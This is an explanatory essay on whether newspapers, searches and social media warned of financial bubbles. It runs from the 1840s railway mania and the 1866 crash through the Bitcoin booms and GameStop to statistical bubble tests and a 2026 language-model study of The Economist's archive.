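Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, compared the weekly prices of 591 railway shares with newspaper coverage from 1843 to 1850. Their main source was the Railway Times, the most widely read of several railway papers. Railway companies paid it an estimated £14,000 a week for advertising, which gave it a motive to encourage the boom.

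| Year | Words per issue | Share that was advertising | Positive words in editorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 46,257 | 15.0% | 10.2% |
| 1844 | 53,842 | 31.8% | 11.0% |
| 1845 | 81,788 | 54.9% | 11.6% |
| 1846 | 65,552 | 23.6% | 11.4% |
| 1847 | 53,392 | 19.1% | 10.7% |
| 1848 | 43,832 | 16.5% | 10.3% |

The tone of the editorials hardly changed between 1843 and 1845. The share of positive words rose by 1.4 percentage points, about as much as it normally varied from week to week. Advertising changed far more. In 1845 the paper carried about seven words of advertising for every word of editorial. But advertising would not have given an early warning either, because it rose most sharply in the autumn of 1845, when the crash was starting.

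Campbell and colleagues also read the articles from October 1843 to October 1847 and scored them by hand, rating reports of past events separately from forecasts, which a word-counting program cannot do. Share prices affected the paper's later tone. Favourable reports of past events may have been followed by slightly higher prices, which would make sense if investors learned facts from them. The paper's optimistic forecasts had no detectable effect on prices.

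The amount of coverage a company got made little difference to how its shares did either. Shares in the companies that the railway papers mentioned most did better than shares in those they never mentioned, but the papers wrote mostly about large companies. The Great Western Railway alone appeared in 14 per cent of the Railway Times' columns. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for size and other characteristics.

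Campbell and colleagues attribute the boom and crash to investors following dividends, which were rising during the boom. In the autumn of 1845, a poor harvest threatened the economy, and hundreds of proposed lines threatened to take traffic from existing ones. Dividends began to fall in 1847 and had dropped from 7 to 3 per cent by 1850. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the newspapers' main role was to give investors facts. Company and parliamentary reports filled about half of the Railway Times between 1843 and 1850. The advertisements may also have helped the boom indirectly by making it easy to invest in new lines. A typical advertisement described the proposed route, listed its prominent local supporters and included a form for buying shares.

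### Did critical articles stop the railway boom?

Some editors opposed the boom well before it ended. The Economist ran a strongly worded article against railway speculation on 5 April 1845, arguing that many shareholders would be unable to pay the later instalments on their shares. The Times first raised the alarm in an editorial on 1 July, asking where the money to build the lines would come from. Share prices kept rising through the summer and began to crash in October.

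For nine weeks in a row, the editors of the Railway Times used their leading article to accuse The Times of driving prices down. Campbell and colleagues tested the accusation by measuring how railway share prices changed in the week after each critical or cautious editorial. On average, the shares rose by 0.38 per cent after editorials in The Times, and by the same amount after those in The Economist. They also did better than the shares of large companies in other industries.

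This average covers editorials from 1843 to 1850, including early ones on railway regulation that had little to do with share prices. It is good evidence that a single editorial did not usually cause a fall within a week. It does not rule out that months of criticism gradually wore down investors' confidence and so increased the effect of the harvest and the flood of new companies. But by October the critics were mostly repeating arguments they had first made up to five or six months before.

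The Economist's warnings also reached few people. In 1845 it sold about 2,900 copies a week, compared with 6,800 for the Railway Times and around 26,000 a day for The Times. Readers seem to have changed their minds about whom to trust after the boom. Between 1845 and 1850 the Railway Times lost 76 per cent of its circulation, while The Economist gained 32 per cent.

### Walter Bagehot and the crash of 1866

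Another railway boom misled The Economist. Walter Bagehot, a banker still famous for arguing that central banks should lend freely in a crisis, became its editor in 1861. Odlyzko (2023), in *Bagehot's giant bubble failure*, checked the magazine's leading articles from the 1860s to see whether he had warned readers of the crash of May 1866.

In the early 1860s, when promoters were setting up many new finance companies, Bagehot wrote about the risks. The disasters he feared did not happen, and over the next few years the leading articles became more relaxed. Like many others, he came to think that Britain had entered a new economic era. The tone of the articles became more worried shortly before the crash, but he was still surprised by how bad it was.

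Bagehot mainly missed how much money was going into railways. Odlyzko estimates in a 2024 revision of the paper that the industry spent about £200 million, roughly a fifth of a year's national output, mostly within five years. The network grew from about 10,000 to 15,000 miles. Railway companies and their contractors raised much of the money in new and complicated ways that the official figures did not capture properly. Bagehot relied on faulty statistics and overlooked better ones, some of which The Economist had published.

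Bagehot gets some credit for suspecting Overend, Gurney, the finance house whose collapse set off the panic. But his suspicion amounted to one mild article in mid-1865, when the company first sold shares to the public. He later blamed the libel laws for its mildness. Marmaduke Blake Sampson, the financial editor of The Times, warned readers far more strongly, though with few figures. Sampson was not always a disinterested critic. After he left the paper in 1874, it emerged that a notorious company promoter had paid him large sums.

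The Economist became less critical during this boom as the danger grew. Its leading articles expressed worry in the early 1860s, were relatively calm for several years, and expressed worry again only late, before the crash. Anyone who uses the magazine's archive to measure past booms, as one index covering 170 years does, should allow for the possibility that its editors were misled too.

Odlyzko's study covers only the leading articles and credits all of them to Bagehot, although the economist William Newmarch is known to have written some. The tone elsewhere in the magazine may have been more or less alarmed than in those articles.

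### Warnings that came early

Critical articles appeared before the peak of each of these booms, but most investors kept buying. A famous warning during the dot-com boom came in December 1996, when Alan Greenspan, the head of America's central bank, asked whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed share prices too high. The table lists it alongside warnings from the 19th century.

| Warning | Date | What happened next |
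|---|---|---|
| The Economist on railway shares | April 1845 | Prices rose until the summer and crashed in October |
| The Times on railway shares | July 1845 | Prices crashed in October |
| Bagehot on new finance companies | Early 1860s | Crises in 1866 and 1867 |
| Bagehot on the Suez Canal's finances | August 1863 | The canal eventually became extremely profitable |
| Bagehot on the money market | January 1873 | Crashes in Central Europe and the United States that year |
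| Greenspan on share prices | December 1996 | The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 and bottomed out in October 2002 |

The time between warning and crash varied from about three months to more than three years, so early warnings were of some use to investors who could accept missing gains in the meantime. An investor who sold on Greenspan's remark, with the Nasdaq at about 1,300, would have seen the index almost quadruple before it fell to 1,114 by October 2002. Greenspan was eventually right about the level of prices, but his remark was useless for choosing when to sell. Someone who sold railway shares in April 1845 would have missed a few months of gains, but by 1850 prices had fallen well below their April 1845 level.

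Some readers may have acted on the warnings, since an average price can keep rising while some readers sell, and nobody counted those who did. Bagehot credited James Wilson, who ran The Economist during the railway boom of the 1840s, with saving some investors from ruin. In 1856 Bagehot had written that warnings help only at the start of a boom. Later in the boom, he wrote, "Everybody is seen speculating; and what every one does must be judicious."

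The table over-represents warnings that came true, because historians look for them after a crash. Careful sceptics are sometimes wrong too. In the Suez entry, Bagehot reasonably doubted the canal promoters' forecasts, but the canal did become profitable, much later than promised and after new technology that nobody had expected. An earlier railway boom, in the 1830s, is an even better example. It was wildly speculative, with spending of about 12 per cent of a year's national output, yet Odlyzko estimates that its investors earned more than they would have in the rest of the market. Anyone who stayed out because newspapers called it a mania would have earned less.

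## Search and social media in the crypto booms

It is hard to tell how much of a stock boom came from publicity, because share prices can also rise when companies earn more. Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, has no earnings, dividends or interest, and its software fixes the supply of new coins in advance, so changes in its price come mostly from changes in demand. Kristoufek (2014), in the talk *What are the main drivers of the Bitcoin price?*, also described the early market as very shallow and almost impossible to sell short, which left few professionals to trade against excited buyers.

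Most cryptocurrency buyers have been private investors. *Cryptocurrency as an Investable Asset Class* (2025), a review of the research, reports that they tend to buy shares and gold after prices fall but cryptocurrencies after prices rise. They also tend to hold small amounts of a few coins for short periods.

Crypto has also had several booms in little more than a decade, and its online records are unusually complete. Anyone can download every Bitcoin transaction since 2009, and Google and Wikipedia data cover most of the same period.

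### Four booms, with searches beside prices

About every four years, the Bitcoin software halves the number of new coins it pays to "miners", the people whose computers process transactions. *Regularity in Cryptocurrency Market Cycles* (Zatwarnicki, Stolarski and Lewoniewski, 2026) uses these halvings to divide Bitcoin's history into cycles, and compares the total value of all cryptocurrencies with Google searches for Bitcoin and views of its English Wikipedia article.

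| Market peak | Total value at peak | Fall to the lowest point | Google searches peaked | Wikipedia views peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2013 | Bitcoin only, estimated | 84%, by January 2015 | No data | No data |
| 7 January 2018 | $0.69 trillion | 87%, by December 2018 | 9 December 2017 | 9 December 2017 |
| 8 November 2021 | $2.90 trillion | 74%, by November 2022 | 20 May 2021 | 8 February 2021 |
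| 6 October 2025 | $4.22 trillion | 52%, by June 2026 | 11 November 2024 | 6 December 2024 |

Attention peaked before the market in all three booms, by 29 days in the first, at least 172 days in the second, and more than 300 days in the third. The 29-day figure overstates the first gap, because Bitcoin's own price peaked in mid-December 2017, about a week after searches did, and smaller coins kept the total market rising into January. Zatwarnicki and colleagues warn that their dates for the attention peaks could be off by several days.

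In 2021, Bitcoin passed $60,000 in April, lost about half its value by July, and reached a new high in November. Google searches peaked on 20 May, the day after one of the year's worst crashes. That was about five weeks after the spring high and nearly six months before the autumn one, so whether searches peaked before or after the price depends on which high is used.

Searches rise when people are frightened as well as when they are excited. Zatwarnicki and colleagues used the median of each seven-day period to remove short spikes. Without that smoothing, the peak in Google searches in the latest cycle moves from November 2024 to 6 February 2026, during a steep fall in prices. The search peak therefore comes 329 days before the market peak with smoothing and 123 days after it without. On 20 November 2026, "bitcoin price" was again among the top searches in the United States as people followed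 a headline about a sell-off, according to EconoTimes' *Google searches track bitcoin and property as Hacker News favors AI* (2026).

Prices are still falling. On 2 December, *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle* (Belov, 2026) put Bitcoin 53 per cent below its record. Two days later, Coingecko's *Bitcoin Price* showed about $45,000, roughly 64 per cent below the record of about $126,000. The total value of all coins was $1.8 trillion, less than half its October 2025 peak, so June was probably not the low point.

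### The two loops

Garcia, Tessone and colleagues' study of Bitcoin's early years is still the most detailed account of how attention and price might feed each other. They found two loops, one running through online talk and the other through new users. The table gives the weight of each link from one day to the next. A weight of 0.1 means that a change of one standard deviation today goes with a change of 0.1 standard deviations tomorrow.

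| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| Price to searches | 0.386 |
| Searches to tweets | 0.243 |
| Tweets to price | 0.100 |
| Searches to new users | 0.158 |
| New users to price | 0.137 |
| Searches to price, directly | −0.233 |

When Bitcoin's price rises, more people search for it on Google, probably because the press reports the rise. New users then push the price up further because supply can't expand to meet their demand. An extra 10,000 downloads of the Bitcoin software were associated with a price increase of $3.80.

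Garcia and colleagues concluded that the loops imply a constant upward push on the price. But their own weights suggest that the loops are weak. Multiplying the weights along a loop shows how much of a price rise comes back to the price:

- Through tweets: 0.386 × 0.243 × 0.100 ≈ 0.009
- Through new users: 0.386 × 0.158 × 0.137 ≈ 0.008
- Through searches alone: 0.386 × −0.233 ≈ −0.090

The direct route lowers the price by about five times as much as the two loops raise it. This negative effect may come mostly from a few crashes, so the loops could still push prices up gently on ordinary days. They could also work over weeks, which a one-day model would miss. Even so, the loops are too weak to explain a boom in which Bitcoin rose from $13 to over $1,000 within a year.

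Garcia and colleagues found the loops only in the later part of their data, the year after November 2012. They split the data where the price had fallen to the electricity cost of making a bitcoin, which they treated as a minimum for its true value. There may have been too little data from the early years to detect the loops. The electricity cost is also an unreliable minimum, because Kristoufek found that the price tended to move before the computing power that miners used. When the price rises, more miners join, which raises the cost of making a coin.

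The model gave the right direction for all ten of the largest daily rises in the final period and nine of the ten largest falls. The researchers had fitted the model to those same days, so these results don't show how well it would predict other days.

### Why searches jumped before some crashes

Searches jumped the day before some of the largest price falls. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people respond to bad news, such as a security breach at an exchange, by looking it up before they sell. An attack on Mt. Gox, then the largest exchange, accompanied the crash of June 2011. On this view, the searches come from people gathering information and do not cause the crash.

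Time zones could produce the same pattern. *Social signals and algorithmic trading of Bitcoin* (2015), a later study that used similar data, notes that Google's day follows Pacific time. Google's Monday therefore ends at 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Greenwich. If Bitcoin crashed at 3 a.m. Greenwich time on Tuesday, Google would count the resulting searches towards Monday, while the price data would show the fall on Tuesday. Unless researchers adjust for the difference, the searches will seem to have come first.

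Besides the time difference, Google published its figures a day late, so even a genuine one-day warning would have reached a trader after the crash.

### Interest pushes both ways

Kristoufek had already found in a 2013 paper, *BitCoin meets Google Trends and Wikipedia*, that prices and searches affected each other. More interest pushed Bitcoin's price further up when it was above its recent trend and further down when it was below.

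Because of this asymmetry, a trader can't tell from search volume alone which way the price will move. Suppose searches double in a week when Bitcoin is 20 per cent above trend, and double again in a week when it is 20 per cent below. The two jumps look identical on Google Trends, but by Kristoufek's account the price should then rise in the first case and fall in the second, because searches mainly amplify whatever the price was already doing.

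Whether searches or price leads has also changed over time. In a later version of the 2014 talk, *What Are the Main Drivers of the Bitcoin Price?*, Kristoufek used wavelets, which measure how closely two series move together at different dates and over different lengths of time. Price led searches until mid-2012. Searches clearly led price from January to April 2013, in swings lasting one to three months. After that there was no obvious leader. Whether a study found that searches predict price could therefore depend on which months it covered.

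### Studies that find prediction

The most influential evidence that attention predicts crypto prices comes from *Risks and Returns of Cryptocurrency* (Liu and Tsyvinski, 2018), which compared each week's searches for a coin with the average of the previous four weeks, using data up to May 2018. After searches for Bitcoin rose by one standard deviation, its price rose by an extra 1.84 per cent the following week and 2.30 per cent the week after. The extra gain in the first week was 4.36 per cent for Ethereum and 10.86 per cent for Ripple, both smaller coins. The result was similar for tweets about Bitcoin.

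These effects are about ten times as large as those in ordinary shares, but crypto prices also move far more. Bitcoin gained an average of 3.79 per cent a week over the period, with a standard deviation of 16.64 per cent. Searches explained only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation.

Searches also rose in the same week as the price and in the week after. Bitcoin had strong momentum, meaning that a week of high returns tended to be followed by another. A one-standard-deviation rise in the price predicted a further gain of about 3.2 per cent the next week, more than searches did. The model for searches included no other predictors, so some of their apparent predictive power could be momentum from earlier price rises.

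Liu and Tsyvinski also found that the type of search mattered. They divided searches for "Bitcoin hack" by searches for "Bitcoin", and when this ratio rose by one standard deviation, Bitcoin returned 2.75 per cent less the following week. A count of all Bitcoin searches mixes curiosity with alarm, which helps explain why Garcia and colleagues found a negative effect of searches over one day while Liu and Tsyvinski found a positive one over two weeks. Liu and Tsyvinski's 2021 journal version still concludes that attention strongly forecasts returns.

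In 2017, Ross Phillips and Denise Gorse, computer scientists at University College London, applied a model that health researchers use to detect flu outbreaks to activity on the discussion site Reddit. The model assumes that each coin is either in an outbreak of excitement or not, and estimates this hidden state from signs such as the number of posts and new subscribers. A trading program then bought coins when an outbreak seemed to have begun and sold them when it seemed to be over.

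The program beat simply holding the coins, and *Forecasting and trading cryptocurrencies with machine learning under changing market conditions* lists it among the successful strategies. However, the data covered only a few coins in a young market. A rule that buys when the market is rising and stays out when it falls could also do well using only past prices.

Phillips and Gorse (2018), in *Cryptocurrency price drivers*, found that the medium-term link between online activity and prices is much stronger during bubble-like periods. Short-lived links mostly came from particular events, such as hacks. A model built during a boom will therefore tend to predict prices less well afterwards, and averaging over calm and bubble-like years will understate the link in booms and overstate it in calm periods.

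### Studies that find attention following

Urquhart (2018), in *What Causes the Attention of Bitcoin?*, studied daily data for 2010 to 2017. Americans searched for Bitcoin more the day after it traded heavily or its price swung sharply, and two days after its price rose. Urquhart concluded that searches did not help predict returns, volatility or trading volume.

One of Urquhart's results conflicts with the paper's conclusion that searches do not help to predict returns. Over the full seven years, the Granger test suggests that they did, at the usual 5 per cent level. The effect disappears when Urquhart splits the data at October 2013 and tests each part separately, so it may have come from the change in the market between the two periods. Even so, the conclusion is less clear-cut than the paper implies.

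Urquhart's results conflict more seriously with those of Garcia and colleagues. Urquhart's earlier period runs from July 2012 to October 2013, almost the same months in which Garcia and colleagues found the loops. The effect of price on searches was the strongest link they found, but Urquhart found no such effect in that period. Urquhart used American searches and prices from a different exchange, and modelled two series at a time instead of four. It is still worrying that these choices can erase such a strong result.

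Aslanidis, Bariviera and López (2021) found in *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention* that returns and attention influenced each other for up to six days. Volatility helped predict later attention more than attention helped predict later volatility.

In *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices*, Auer, Cornelli and colleagues (2022) at the Bank for International Settlements measured buyers more directly by tracking more than 200 crypto trading apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. The average number of people using the apps each day rose from about 119,000 to more than 32 million. Increases in user numbers came about two months after increases in the Bitcoin price.

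New users could also have raised the price, so Auer and colleagues looked for price changes with another cause. In mid-2021 the Chinese authorities cracked down on Bitcoin mining, and in early 2022 unrest broke out in Kazakhstan, another mining centre. Both events moved the world price, and the number of new users in other countries changed in response. This is good evidence that price brings in users, though news of a crackdown might itself discourage some newcomers. It doesn't rule out an effect of users on price.

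About 73 per cent of new users downloaded a crypto app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022. If each had bought $100 of Bitcoin a month, 81 per cent would have lost money, and the typical user would have lost $431 of the $900 they put in. Meanwhile, the largest holders were selling. New users may therefore keep the price up for a while, but they also give early owners someone to sell to.

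### How far the findings fit together

Differences in the time scale resolve some of the disagreement.

| Study | Period | Time scale | What tended to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 2010–2013 | Days | Price before searches, then tweets and users before price |
| Urquhart | 2010–2017 | Days | Volatility, trading and returns before searches |
| Liu and Tsyvinski | 2011–2018 | Weeks | Searches before returns, and returns before searches |
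| Zatwarnicki and colleagues | 2015–2026 | Weeks | Market moves before attention, mostly |
| Auer and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Months | Price before new users |

A price rise could lead to more searches within days, a little extra buying over the next two weeks, and many new app users within two months. Each study would then cover a different part of the same process.

The results of the two weekly studies are also closer than they seem. Zatwarnicki and colleagues found that attention had correlations of 0.10 to 0.30 with the market's move in the week before, but only 0.05 to 0.14 with its move in the following week. They saw no evidence in this that attention consistently leads the market. Liu and Tsyvinski measured nearly the same small effect but called it a forecast. They reported that searches explained about 1 per cent of the next week's returns, which is equivalent to a correlation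 of about 0.1.

But differences in time scale cannot explain why Urquhart disagrees with Garcia and colleagues about the same months. In most of this research, one or two enormous booms dominate the sample, so 386 weeks of data contain much less independent evidence than 386 separate trials would. Google data also leave out many of the buyers, because BTC China was the largest exchange in December 2013 and most people in China did not use Google.

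As with ordinary shares, attention is a better guide to how much people trade than to where the price will go. *Social media and bitcoin metrics* examined daily changes in 2017 and 2018. Searches correlated with the volume of Bitcoin transactions that day (0.54) but hardly at all with the change in price (−0.04).

### GameStop

In January 2021 the same loop occurred in the shares of GameStop, a struggling American chain of video game shops. Hedge funds had sold short more of its shares than were freely available to trade, and members of WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum, encouraged each other to buy. Some had been making the case for the shares for more than a year, so talk alone was not enough to start a boom.

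GameStop shares closed at about $17 on 4 January 2021 and $348 on 27 January. The rise made headlines around the world, and WallStreetBets grew from about two million members to more than eight million by early February. Most of the new members joined after the shares' highest close, so they were following the price, as were the people who downloaded crypto apps.

On 28 January the trading app Robinhood and several other brokers stopped customers from buying GameStop shares but still let them sell. Public attention was close to its height, yet the share closed 44 per cent lower. Some owners may have sold in panic, so the restriction may not explain the whole fall. Still, the fall suggests that attention raises prices by leading people to buy, and has little effect when they cannot. By 19 February the price was about $41, and in March it climbed back above $200.

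GameStop differs from Bitcoin in two ways that matter for the loop. First, short sellers who give up have to buy shares, which pushes the price up further. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, later concluded that these purchases were only a small part of the buying and that enthusiasm for the share had kept its price high. Second, a company can issue more shares, as GameStop did in April and June, raising about $1.7 billion. Hype therefore gave the company money to spend, which a rise in Bitcoin's price cannot do for Bitcoin.

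### Fake posts, paid posts and missing data

Each link in the loop depends on a count, and some counts are easy to fake. Suppose a coin gets 2,000 posts a day, 500 of them from automated accounts. If its promoters triple the automated posts, the total rises by half to 3,000, although no more people are interested. A model that uses post counts to measure word of mouth would then predict a higher price.

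Counts of Bitcoin users have a similar weakness, because one person can create any number of addresses for free. Garcia and colleagues merged addresses that appeared to belong to the same owner. Unlike the raw count, the merged count contained information about later prices.

Searches and page views are harder to fake, but they can still contain errors. On 24 and 25 April 2024, views of Wikipedia's articles on Bitcoin and cryptocurrency rose to four to seven times their usual level without any matching event in the market. Zatwarnicki and colleagues think automated traffic was probably responsible. They also found an eightfold rise in Google's search index for Bitcoin in September 2019, with no matching change in prices, page views or searches for cryptocurrency. They excluded those 28 days, which would otherwise have made searches seem to peak in September 2019 instead of December 2017.

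Paid promotion is a different problem, because real people see the posts and some of them buy. In 2022 the television personality Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle charges that she promoted a cryptocurrency on Instagram without disclosing her $250,000 fee. Promoters who already own a coin can buy publicity, wait for the price to rise and sell. The posts then come before the price rise and pass a Granger test, but they only reflect when the promoters planned to sell.

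Regulators and exchanges can use attention data to monitor markets. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) describes a system that flags a jump in attention for investigation when returns and volatility are also abnormal. The system doesn't try to forecast returns.

Researchers are also losing access to the data. Garcia and colleagues got their tweets from Topsy, a search service that Apple bought and then closed in 2015. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data and Reddit started charging for heavy use. Anyone repeating the early studies on the 2025 boom would have to pay for the posts or use a different source, and could not easily tell a change in investors' behaviour from a change in the data.

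### After the funds arrived

In January 2024, American regulators allowed funds that hold Bitcoin directly to trade on stock exchanges. Professional investors can now buy Bitcoin as they would a share, and they have little reason to look it up on Google or Wikipedia. If they set the price, public attention should matter less.

| | 2017–18 peak | 2021 peak | 2024–25 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views a day | 231,000 | 38,000 | 13,000 |
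| Google index | 62 | 48 | 39 |
| Total market value | $0.69 trillion | $2.90 trillion | $4.22 trillion |
| Wikipedia views per $1 billion | 335 | 13 | 3 |

The market grew about sixfold between the first and last of these peaks while attention shrank, which fits the idea that funds have replaced some individual investors. But Wikipedia views fell by 94 per cent and the Google index by only 37 per cent, and a loss of public interest alone should have reduced them by more similar amounts. Many people may have stopped reading the Wikipedia article because they had learned what Bitcoin is. Zatwarnicki and colleagues also suggest that people now find information through social media, trading apps and AI assistants, but say their data cannot separate these explanations.

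Relative to the start of each cycle, the peaks in both search interest and market value have become smaller. Over the three cycles, Google searches peaked at 25.5, 3.3 and 1.8 times their level on the day of the halving, and the market's value peaked at 66, 12.5 and 1.8 times its level on that day. This pattern is consistent with a continuing link between attention and the market.

Private investors, not just professionals, can buy the funds through an ordinary broker, and they may follow the price just as app users did. Belov reports that investors withdrew $6.2 billion from the funds as Bitcoin fell. Daily fund flows could be a better record of demand than searches, since they track money moving in and out rather than interest in the topic.

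A direct test would fit the same daily model to the years before and after January 2024 and compare the weights on each link. Zatwarnicki and colleagues leave such formal tests to future work. Until someone runs them, the idea that attention's influence on crypto prices has faded is a plausible guess based on three peaks.

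## Can attention tell when a boom will end?

In the last three crypto booms, public attention peaked anywhere from a month to almost a year before the market did. That lead varies too much to predict when a boom will end, but attention might still show that a crash has become more likely. To judge whether it does, it helps to know how often booms end in a crash and how much of that risk can be seen from prices alone.

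### How often a boom ends in a crash

The economist Eugene Fama defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and doubts that bubbles occur in share prices. According to Planet Money's radio report *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Fama challenged other economists in 2013 to predict the next one. Robin Greenwood of Harvard took up the challenge with two colleagues.

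Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, searched American data since the 1920s for industries whose share prices had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. In 21 of them, the industry then crashed, meaning that its share prices fell by at least 40 per cent within the next two years. Health care, whose shares more than doubled in the late 1970s, was among the 19 that did not crash.

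The chance of a crash rose steeply with the size of the boom.

| Industry's two-year rise, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Yet the industries that had doubled did about as well as the market, on average, over the following two years, because the booms that continued made up for those that crashed. If half the industries lose 40 per cent and the other half gain 60 per cent, the average is a gain of 10 per cent. So a crash is more likely after a sharp rise, but selling isn't profitable on average, which doesn't meet Fama's requirement of a predictable decline.

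In the booms that ended in a crash, prices typically peaked about half a year after the industry first met the definition of a boom, by which time they had risen about another 30 per cent. The estimated 80 per cent chance of a crash after a 150 per cent rise rests on very few cases, so the true chance could be well below that.

Greenwood and colleagues found that some features of a boom helped distinguish booms that crashed from booms that didn't, including rising volatility, heavy trading, accelerating prices and companies issuing a lot of new shares. Attention data might help too, since searches and posts accompany heavy trading. But exchanges already publish trading volumes every day, so search counts would be useful only if they added information that the volumes lack.

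Whole national markets crash less often than single industries. William Goetzmann, a financial historian at Yale, studied share markets around the world since the start of the 20th century. Markets that doubled in a year, after allowing for inflation, had a 6.9 per cent chance of halving in the next year and a 17.2 per cent chance over the next five. They were more likely to double again than to lose their gains. Goetzmann argues that people overrate the danger because they remember the booms that ended badly and forget the rest.

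The two studies reach different results partly because a country's market contains dozens of industries whose booms and slumps offset each other, and partly because a halving is a stricter standard than a 40 per cent fall. AI shares are somewhere between the two cases, because they are concentrated in a few industries that now make up a large part of the American market.

Older data weaken the case further. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler repeated Greenwood and colleagues' test on American records from 1792 to 2024, according to an abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution. They found that booms predicted volatile prices but did not reliably predict a crash. Researchers who studied message boards during the dot-com boom reached a similar conclusion about the number of posts.

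### A test for explosive prices

Other economists look at the shape of a price rise instead of its size. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published the best-known test of this kind in 2015. It is based on the idea that in a bubble, the higher prices are, the faster they rise. The core is one equation:

change this month = a + b × last month's level + error

The sign of b determines how the series behaves. In this invented example, the level is a share price divided by yearly dividends.

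| | Expected change from a level of 20 | Expected change from a level of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| b = −0.05, a = 1.5 (pulled back towards 30) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| b = 0, a = 0 (random walk) | 0 | 0 |
| b = +0.05, a = 0 (explosive) | +1 | +2 |

The test then works like this:

1. Divide the price by dividends or earnings, so that a rise that merely matches higher profits doesn't count.
2. Choose a month, and fit the equation to many stretches of data that all end in that month but start at different dates.
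3. For each stretch, divide the estimate of b by its margin of error. Keep the largest result.
4. Generate thousands of random walks on a computer, treat them in the same way, and find the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed.
5. If the real result is above that value, the month counts as explosive. A bubble begins in the first such month and ends when the result drops back below the line.

The method uses many starting dates because a single test over all the data would miss a boom and its crash, which together look like a series that returns to normal. Step 4 accounts for the largest of many results often being high by luck. The test for each month uses only data up to that month, so an investor could in principle run it as the boom unfolds.

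The test warns long before a crash and is slow to signal that the episode has ended. An earlier version, which Phillips and Yu developed with Yangru Wu, dates the start of the Nasdaq's explosive phase to the middle of 1995, when the index stood at about 930. The index's lowest point after the crash was 1,114, so someone who sold at the first warning would have received less than someone who sold at the bottom. In the monthly figures for the S&P 500, the dot-com episode ends only in the summer of 2001, more than a year after the peak.

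Phillips and Shi have since applied their methods to AI. In *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026) studied the "Magnificent Seven", the American technology companies that dominated the market's rise. They found clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia, and warned that people who own index funds may be less diversified than they think.

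The test detects explosive prices, but explosive prices can be justified. If investors have good reason to expect profits to grow faster and faster, prices will rise faster than current earnings, and step 1 won't correct for it. Martínez García and Pavlidis, in *Bubbling Up?*, avoided this problem for American housing. They took consumers' forecasts of house prices from a survey, added up the forecast errors over time, and tested whether the total was explosive. This method doesn't require an estimate of what a house is worth. They found signs of speculation across the country and in many social groups. A similar survey of investors in AI shares would be a useful check on the results for Nvidia.

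### Curves that predict their own end

One family of models tries to forecast the date when a boom will end. The log-periodic power law model, which physicists developed, assumes that imitation among traders makes prices rise faster and faster, with swings that get shorter as the end approaches:

log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m × cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

Here t is today's date and T is the critical time, when a crash is most likely. The cosine term produces the swings. If each swing is half as long as the one before, the peaks might come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before T, so someone who has seen the first three can estimate T. But the equation has seven adjustable numbers, so it will also fit many price rises that don't end in a crash.

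*Diagnostics of Rational Expectation Financial Bubbles with Stochastic Mean-Reverting Termination Times* (2009) uses a version in which the estimate of when the bubble will end can drift from day to day. Its alarms for the S&P 500 came in clusters before four large falls, including clusters within a year and a half of the October 1987 crash and the turmoil of August 1998. For the Nasdaq, alarms ran from at least early 1997 to 2000. Another, smaller cluster ended in April 1994, and no large price movement followed.

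A warning that lasts three years is little help to someone deciding when to sell. August 1998 is also a doubtful success, because Russia's debt default set off the turmoil, and American share prices contained no information about that. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008), a review of this work, adds that the model can only give probabilities. A crash may come before T or not at all, and about a third of bubbles deflate gradually.

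### Experts before a crash

Analysts and journalists seem to give little more warning of a crash than prices do. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied American companies whose shares had soared and then crashed, covering more than 5,000 crashes according to Evidence Investor, an investment blog. As prices surged, analysts forecast exceptional earnings growth and high returns, and few investors sold short, according to the abstract in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025). News stories rarely used the word "bubble", even during the crash.

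Analysts disagreed mostly about how optimistic to be. Evidence Investor also cites earlier research by Brunnermeier and Nagel, who found that hedge funds bought technology shares during the dot-com boom instead of betting against them. Press coverage of a company grew as its share price rose, as tends to happen in booms, but the extra articles contained few warnings.

The shares with the most bullish analyst forecasts had the highest risk of a crash, so very favourable sentiment can be a bad sign. This makes it hard to build a simple index of tone, because a researcher who assumes that cheerful words are good news will misread the tone when the risk of a crash is highest.

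### 170 years of The Economist

The largest attempt to use text to warn of crashes came out in November 2026. Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge used language models to analyse The Economist's archive. The study attracted a lot of attention because one of its models estimated a 97 per cent chance of an AI bubble.

The archive holds about 796,000 articles, according to *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026). The models identified about 468,000 that discussed financial markets in some depth, or roughly 230 a month. They scored each one for particular signs of a bubble and for how intensely it described speculation. The language they looked for included excessive speculation, worries about valuations, warnings from regulators and investor mania, according to *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫*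 (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. The researchers then fed the scores into three statistical models that weighted them differently, and compared the results with 22 known bubbles in ten countries.

Warnings were far too common. On average, the articles implied about a 20 per cent chance of a major collapse within six months, according to Toby Nangle's Financial Times column on the paper, quoted in *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026). The implied chance never fell below 12 per cent, and The Economist printed bubble warnings in every month of the 170 years. Collapses followed 5.7 per cent of the time, equivalent to about 19 collapses over the whole period.

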